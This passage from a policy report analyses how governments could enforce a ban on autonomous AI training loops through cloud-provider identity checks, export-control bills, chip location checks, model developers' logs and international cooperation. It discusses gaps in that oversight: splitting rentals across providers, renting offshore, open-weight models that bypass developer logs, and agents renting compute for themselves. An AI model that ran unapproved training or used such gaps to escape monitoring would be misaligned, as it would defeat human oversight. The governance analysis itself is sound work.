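Prosecutors would have to prove that the researcher used the computers and that no person decided each step. For the third model clause, they would also need to show where the researcher was. Payment and log-in records could help show who used the computers and from where, though a log-in address is imperfect evidence of either. Evidence that the agent worked autonomously would have to come from its instructions, its logs or a witness.

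If the provider is American, investigators can use the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires providers under US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored. Congress passed the act after Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland, arguing that an American warrant did not apply there. If the California employee rented from an American company's data center in Malaysia, prosecutors could demand the account records with a subpoena and the stored files with a warrant.

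The act doesn't require providers to create or keep records. Investigators can ask a provider to preserve what it has, but that won't recover logs the customer has already deleted. The act also doesn't oblige a provider to decrypt files when only the customer has the key. An American company that supplies only the building and electricity may have no access to a tenant's servers. If handing over the data would violate Malaysian law, the provider might also ask an American court to limit the order.

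Other countries can get some data directly from American providers. Britain and Australia can do so when investigating serious crime, under agreements with the United States, but their orders cannot target Americans or people in the United States. If Britain adopted a ban with a long enough prison sentence, it might use its agreement to investigate a British researcher in Malaysia who rented from an American provider. The European Union's e-evidence regulation, due to apply from August 2026, will give French authorities a similar power over cloud providers that offer services in the EU.

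None of these powers helps much with a Malaysian provider that has no business outside the region. Investigators would need their own country's justice ministry to request the records from Malaysia, normally under a mutual legal assistance treaty, in which countries agree to gather evidence for each other. The United States has such a treaty with Malaysia. Malaysian authorities would then obtain the records under their own law. This process can be slow. In 2013 a US presidential review group found that foreign requests for American records took about ten months on average. A small provider might delete its logs in that time.

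Malaysia could also refuse. Its law on legal assistance generally bars help investigating conduct that would not be an offense in Malaysia, and autonomous training apparently isn't one. This requirement, called dual criminality, applies to the act rather than the name of the offense, so investigators might get help if the researcher had also lied to the provider or stolen model weights from an employer.

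A whistleblower could provide the evidence that is hardest to get from a provider. A colleague may know that nobody looked at the experiments for three weeks, and may have messages to prove it. California protects employees who report suspected violations of state or federal law to the government. Abroad, a witness might have no such protection and might break a confidentiality agreement by speaking. Whistleblowers are most useful against companies, because somebody working alone may have no colleagues who know about the project.

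### Extradition

The United States would need extradition to prosecute an American who had moved to Malaysia, but not to prosecute the employee in California. The two countries' extradition treaty covers only acts that both punish with more than a year in prison, so even an American ban with heavy penalties wouldn't allow extradition if Malaysia had no comparable law. Many countries also refuse to extradite their own citizens, which could protect a researcher who had taken citizenship there.

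The case of Meng Wanzhou, finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, shows how a government can try to satisfy dual criminality by alleging a different offense. Canadian police arrested her in 2018 at the request of the United States, which accused her of lying to the bank HSBC about Huawei's business in Iran. Her lawyers argued that the case was really about American sanctions that Canada did not share. In 2020 a Canadian judge ruled that the alleged deception could amount to fraud in Canada, so the case could proceed. She was never extradited and returned to China in 2021 after an agreement with US prosecutors.

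Extraditing a researcher for another offense, such as fraud, would be of limited use in enforcing a training ban. Under the rule of specialty, a country that extradites a suspect for one offense normally can't try them for a different earlier offense without the other country's consent. The United States could prosecute a researcher extradited from Malaysia for fraud, but it would need Malaysia's permission to add a charge of autonomous training. If extradition failed, the United States could wait for the researcher to come home or, if the law allowed fines, collect one from property they had left in the country, as it did with Blackmer.

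## Which changes would catch more, and what would they cost?

Most proposals for stronger checks would help governments find large training runs, especially those of Chinese companies, but would miss small autonomous loops. Providers could catch more of these loops by asking customers whether a person directs the training, and investigators could do so by using the records of the company whose AI model runs the loop. Both changes have large gaps and depend on cooperation between countries.

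The table shows what each change could reach if governments adopted it.

| Change | American in California renting in Malaysia | Chinese company renting in Southeast Asia | Researcher who has moved abroad | Small loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks for very large customers | only with an American provider | only with an American provider | only with an American provider | no |
| Broader US power over remote access | no | yes | only under the House bill | if regulators set no high threshold |
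| Counting use across providers | if the providers take part | if the providers take part | if the providers take part | only with a low threshold |
| Customer declarations | if the host country requires them | if the host country requires them | if the host country requires them | yes, if customers answer truthfully |
| Location checks on chips | no | only if the chips have moved | no | no |
| Model developers' records | usually | only with a cooperating developer | only with a cooperating developer | yes, unless the customer downloaded the model |

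### Identity checks for the largest customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, October 2023), published shortly before Biden's order on AI, proposed that American cloud providers run detailed checks only on their largest AI customers. The threshold would start at the amount of computing used to train a model like GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Providers would add up the chip-hours they bill each customer and set alerts at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. They would cut off any customer who reached the threshold without passing the check.

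This scheme would cover far fewer customers than the 2024 proposal, but it could include Americans. A California laboratory that rented enough chips in an American company's Malaysian data center would have to identify itself. A Malaysian company that owned its servers would not be covered.

The threshold is also far above the compute used by any published autonomous loop. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 300 times the estimate for Amazon's fine-tuning system. Egan and Heim chose a high threshold because monitoring every AI model would produce too much information to be useful. They expect most customers to use either far more or far less compute than the threshold.

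Even if small loops matter most when somebody uses their discoveries in a large run, as a supporter could argue, the provider could notice that run without finding a violation, because people might direct it themselves.

Egan and Heim also mention AI agents that try to rent computers for themselves. Requiring a real person or company behind every account could stop such an agent, but it would not stop a loop that runs in its owner's account.

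### Cloud providers as intermediaries

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a larger role for cloud providers. Besides securing models and keeping records, providers would verify what customers do and cut off those who break the rules. The records would cover domestic developers of the largest models as well as foreign ones. To protect privacy, providers could report to the government only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

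Some verification might be possible without reading customers' files. Many newer chips have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can certify which program ran without revealing the code or data. A customer could use it to prove that a model was trained on a particular dataset, though Heim and colleagues caution that nobody has fully tested such methods in commercial use. Under a home ban, a customer might prove that its software asks for approval before each experiment, but the chip could not certify that a person had read the request before approving it.

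Many leading laboratories own their data centers or rent from companies that have invested in them. The laboratory and the provider then both profit from fast progress, which gives them unusually strong reasons to file false reports together. Heim and colleagues suggest outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and possibly licenses for providers.

The classification studies of 2024 to 2026 supported part of this plan by showing that providers can often recognize training without opening files, but not whether a person is directing it. US policy has meanwhile moved away from the plan. Trump revoked the order it built on, and the 2026 remote-access rule is based mainly on chip capacity and the customer's parent company.

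### How broadly should the law define cloud services?

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer power over rented chips, but the House and Senate versions cover different services. The Senate text covers only infrastructure as a service (IaaS). Many cloud companies also sell platform as a service (PaaS), in which the provider manages the training software and the customer supplies data and settings. A Chinese company could train a model using either service, so the Senate version would leave training through PaaS uncovered.

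The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommends in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* (2026) that the Senate add platform-as-a-service (PaaS) to the bill, including any managed service that lets a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. IAPS would limit the bill's power to items on the Commerce Control List, which includes advanced AI chips. Adding PaaS would close a gap for autonomous loops, since an agent can order a fine-tuning job from a managed service as easily as it can run one on a rented server.

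The House version also appears to include software as a service (SaaS), finished software that customers use over the internet. IAPS warns that this would in effect let BIS control access to American AI models. Those controls could then cover loops whose owners rent no GPUs because the loops only rewrite scaffolding.

The bills also differ on whose access they would control, though neither covers Americans. The Senate text covers people and organizations connected with China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The House text covers any "foreign person" if the Commerce Secretary decides that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Under the House version, BIS might restrict autonomous training by a French researcher in Malaysia, but it would be enforcing American policy, and France could not count on it to make that decision.

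Such a broad power worries companies. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) notes that the House definition includes even negligent access and could extend to many technologies besides AI chips. The law firm advises companies to plan for losing cloud access while they wait for a license. BIS would have to write regulations before any new duty applied, and it could limit them to large amounts of AI computing. That limit would reduce the burden, but the rules would again miss small training loops.

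Congress may first restrict Chinese companies through another bill, the AI Overwatch Act. The act includes provisions against their remote use of advanced chips abroad, and congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, according to Eastland (2026) in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

### Counting use across providers

A provider that adds up a customer's chip-hours cannot see what the customer rents elsewhere. Suppose a law set a yearly threshold of 10^22 FLOP, and a company split a project the size of Amazon's evenly among eight providers. Each provider would see about 7.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the threshold, even though the whole project used six times the threshold.

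American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers split theirs into smaller amounts to avoid the report, which banks call structuring. US law makes deliberate structuring a crime, and a domestic ban could likewise make it a crime to deliberately split computing rentals to evade the rules.

To detect a customer who rents from several providers, those providers would have to compare customers. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they share without showing each other their full lists. American competition law may restrict such exchanges between rivals. The Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission have said that sharing information about cyber threats is unlikely to raise competition concerns if companies design the exchange well, and Egan and Heim want similar guidance for computing.

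The comparison also needs reliable identities. Egan and Heim would collect tax numbers for companies and government identification numbers for their owners, whereas the 2024 proposal left out national identification numbers. Without these numbers, two providers might miss a match when the same person's name is spelled differently, or wrongly match two people with the same name. Even with accurate numbers, the comparison would fail if the customer used shell companies with false owners.

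Sharing customer data is most practical for very large runs, because few companies can supply enough chips for them. A small loop could run at any of many providers, including university computing centers and small resellers. To catch it, these providers would have to share data about many ordinary customers.

### Asking customers to declare autonomous loops

Providers could ask customers whether an AI system will choose and run training experiments without a person approving each one. They could refuse customers who answered yes or report them to a regulator. This would cost little and, unlike a compute threshold, would address the banned conduct.

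Egan and Heim would have large customers say what their computing is for, but they acknowledge that providers would find the answers hard to verify. Someone who intends to violate a ban may lie. The question could still help, because a false answer might count as fraud in the host country even if autonomous training itself were legal there. Some honest customers would also decide not to proceed once they understood the rule.

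The question would need careful wording. A student who lets a coding assistant fix errors overnight might not know whether to answer yes. If the question covered every use of an agent, most AI developers might eventually have to answer yes, and regulators would learn very little from the answers.

Rewards for whistleblowers could help expose false declarations. The US Senate has passed a bill that would reward people who report illegal chip exports with 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill would also forbid employers from punishing them. A domestic ban could offer similar rewards.

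### Location checks on chips

The Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop smuggling, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to check whether advanced chips sent abroad have gone to a forbidden destination. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). As of early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the defense bill, but Congress had not passed the final version.

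One way to check a chip's location is to send it a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. The bill would not necessarily require this. Rehman (2026), who is not a lawyer, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's version also accepts periodic inspections, and that the department would choose the method. Rehman objects that operators could move smuggled chips before an inspection they knew was coming.

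The Semiconductor Industry Association called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a House Democrat who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that chip tracking was feasible (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and the company did not comment. But Nvidia has since announced that smaller AI cloud companies outside the United States must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations for government audits. This weakens the industry's claim that tracking may be infeasible.

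Location checks would be useful in a case like Megaspeed, where officials suspected that chips had gone to unauthorized users. They would add almost nothing to a home ban, because in all three rental cases the chips can be where the seller sent them. Monitoring software could in principle also report how busy each chip is, which would give regulators some of the evidence they need to recognize training but would not show whether the training was autonomous.

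### The model developer as a second checkpoint

An agent that runs on a commercial model sends the model's developer a query every time it chooses an experiment. The developer can therefore receive the agent's instructions, the results of the last experiment and the code for the next one.

These records are much better evidence of autonomy than GPU activity. The developer's logs could show, for example, that an agent proposed 700 changes to a training program over two days and that no person wrote anything in between. The logs might not prove that the agent worked alone, because a researcher could have reviewed each result outside the conversation. The developer might also find it hard to distinguish such a loop from ordinary software work without reading a lot of confidential code.

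The model's developer holds the same evidence wherever the GPUs are. If an American in California used an American company's model to run training in Malaysia, US investigators could demand the developer's records without help from the Malaysian provider. A French researcher who had moved to Malaysia might leave the same records, but France would need a legal route to the American developer. A Chinese company could use a Chinese model, whose developer would be unlikely to help American officials.

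Developers can also cut off users. In 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere, according to IAPS. Anthropic then shut off access to the models. IAPS found it unclear whether the department's existing powers covered people who only used a model remotely. The case still shows that one company can stop access across many countries without contacting any data center.

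This checkpoint fails when the agent runs on an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download. The queries then stay on the renter's computers and never reach the developer. Fan and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter model ran its experiments on a single GPU, so this option doesn't require much hardware. The checkpoint also fails if a laboratory uses its own model, because the company under investigation then controls the logs.

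Stricter monitoring would give some users a reason to switch to open-weight models. They might have to accept a less capable agent, which would slow or spoil some research. The difference in capability will shrink if open models catch up, so developers' records would probably be most useful against loops that need the strongest commercial models.

Developers may also delete logs after a short time. Requiring them by law to keep the logs would preserve evidence, but it would also mean storing confidential research from many people who had done nothing wrong.

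### Common standards among host countries

A researcher can avoid a national scheme by renting from a provider that the scheme doesn't cover. Egan and Heim therefore want an international body modeled on the Financial Action Task Force, which publicly names countries that don't meet its standards. Members could agree on identity checks, records and customer declarations, and on when to share them.

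Heim and colleagues suggest that American providers could report customers in allied countries to the governments of those countries. If a customer's home country had imposed a ban, its government would receive the report as long as the customer still lived there. This would fail for a French researcher who had settled in Malaysia, because the report would go to Malaysia instead of France.

Some countries might refuse to join in order to attract business, which Heim and colleagues compare to Ireland's use of low corporate taxes. They propose a "club" in which only countries that adopt the standards could buy advanced chips. The United States and its allies have this leverage because they control much of the supply chain, and Malaysia's quick response to the Megaspeed blacklisting suggests it can work.

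A club also needs members to trust how it assesses countries. BIS imposed its November 2026 licensing requirements on Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries without publishing evidence about each country, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026). Governments might comply with such requirements to obtain chips but make little effort to find small loops.

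### Did coordinated rules stop offshore tax evasion?

Offshore banking is the best available evidence on whether international rules stop an activity or move it elsewhere. In April 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties to exchange bank information. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of that year. Almost a third of those treaties were with other havens, so they did nothing to help the countries losing tax.

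Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, studied the results using confidential data from the Bank for International Settlements. The data showed how much residents of each country had in banks in each of 13 havens, every quarter from the end of 2003 to mid-2011. For example, the researchers could compare French deposits in Switzerland before and after the two countries signed a treaty, and with deposits between countries that had none. Their basic equation was:

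log(deposits) = α + β × treaty + country-pair effect + quarter effect + error

"Treaty" is 1 if the two countries have an information-exchange treaty and 0 otherwise. The country-pair effect accounts for lasting differences between pairs, such as distance, and the quarter effect accounts for events that affected everyone, such as the financial crisis. For savers outside the havens, β was −0.116, so a treaty reduced deposits by about 11 percent.

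Some of those deposits belonged to companies with no reason to react to a treaty. If tax evaders owned about half the money, as Johannesen and Zucman assume, the evaders' deposits fell by about 22 percent. Deposits between banks, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, did not change after a treaty. This makes it more likely that the treaties caused the fall.

Much of the money moved to other havens. Each treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by an average of 1.2 percent in every haven with which it still had no treaty. Deposits fell by 15 percent in Guernsey, which signed 19 treaties that met international standards, and rose by 60 percent in Cyprus, which signed two. Total deposits in the havens stayed at about $2.7 trillion.

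Most tax evaders apparently left their money where it was, perhaps because they saw little risk. A government could ask only about a named person it already had good reason to suspect. The United States made 894 such requests under its treaties from 2006 to 2010, while a single Swiss bank admitted it had more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Requests for a cloud provider's records would have the same weakness if the home government didn't know whom to ask about.

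Automatic exchange worked better. Under a standard that the OECD published in 2014, banks report foreign customers' accounts every year, and more than 100 jurisdictions now exchange the information without waiting for a request. In a 2020 paper, Elisa Casi, Christoph Spengel and Barbara Stage estimated that the standard reduced the relevant deposits in havens by roughly a tenth. They also found signs that money had moved to the United States, which had not joined. The EU Tax Observatory, a research center that Zucman directs, later estimated that offshore tax evasion had fallen by about two-thirds in a decade. Broad automatic reporting can therefore reduce evasion substantially, even though a large country outside the system still attracts some of it.

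### Where the comparison with computing fails

Automatic exchange of cloud records would give a home government a list of people to question, most of whom would be doing lawful work. A tax office can detect undeclared wealth by comparing a bank balance with the owner's tax return, but a report that someone rented eight GPUs for a month doesn't show whether a person or an AI chose the experiments.

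Bank deposits also stay in an account for years, while a cloud rental can end within hours, and the customer can then store the finished weights anywhere. Tax authorities that miss the money one year can look for it again the next, but a cloud provider may have deleted its records of the rental by then.

Large-scale computing is easier to control than money in one respect, because a new computing haven needs thousands of advanced chips from a few suppliers, while a new tax haven needs only banks and suitable laws. This gives governments some power over large training runs, but much less over a loop that needs only one server.

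Governments also have less reason to cooperate on a training ban than on tax. Most want to collect tax from their own residents, so exchanging bank data benefits them too. A country that doesn't consider autonomous training dangerous gains little by enforcing another country's ban.

Chinese companies have rented chips they could not buy, which is an example of displacement in computing. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that supports tighter controls, cites a report that Tencent gained access to 15,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips through a Japanese provider. IAPS calculates that Chinese companies' reported foreign rentals could raise China's total AI computing power by about 60 percent in 2026.

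### What stronger checks would cost

**Privacy.** Declarations, model developers' logs and shared customer lists reveal much more about a customer's work than billing totals do. Foreign customers may also worry about who else can obtain the data. Heim and colleagues note that the EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending Europeans' data to the United States because they did not protect privacy well enough. Reporting customers to American officials could face the same challenge. Europeans might more readily accept automatic reports to the customer's own government, but these could endanger researchers from repressive countries.

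BIS estimates that an identity check would cost $39, which is more than the price of renting eight H100s for an hour (about $24). A large provider can automate the checks and spread the cost over many customers, but a small reseller or university center might stop serving unfamiliar customers. Egan and Heim's proposal avoids most of this burden by checking only the largest customers, but a threshold low enough to cover small training loops would bring it back.

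Compliance costs can grow very large, as they have in banking. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide on complying with financial-crime rules in 2022. These figures are not a forecast for cloud companies, because banks perform far more checks than cloud companies would. Light enforcement, however, can make rules ineffective. American banks largely ignored their early reporting duties until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985, after which reports rose sharply.

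Checks that apply only to American providers give customers a reason to rent elsewhere. Honest customers may leave to protect their privacy or avoid delays, and people who intend to break a ban have a stronger reason to leave. The United States would lose revenue from these customers and access to their records. Nobody appears to have measured how many customers would move. Common standards across countries would reduce the loss, as would rules that also cover foreign providers using American chips.

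Rules attached to American chips become weaker if data centers can buy good Chinese alternatives. Egan and Heim warned in 2023 that a complete ban on Chinese companies' cloud access could push China to concentrate on its own technology. BIS maintains that using some Chinese chips, such as Huawei's Ascend series, can violate US export rules because they are made with American technology. But a provider that buys no American chips has much less reason to obey BIS.

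For now, limited supply constrains this displacement. A Tencent executive quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation said the company's most severe problem in developing AI was a shortage of graphics cards and computing resources. Chinese demand may therefore leave few chips for export, although there is little public data on how many Chinese AI chips foreign data centers already have. A frontier training run would need thousands of these chips, while a small loop might need only one server.
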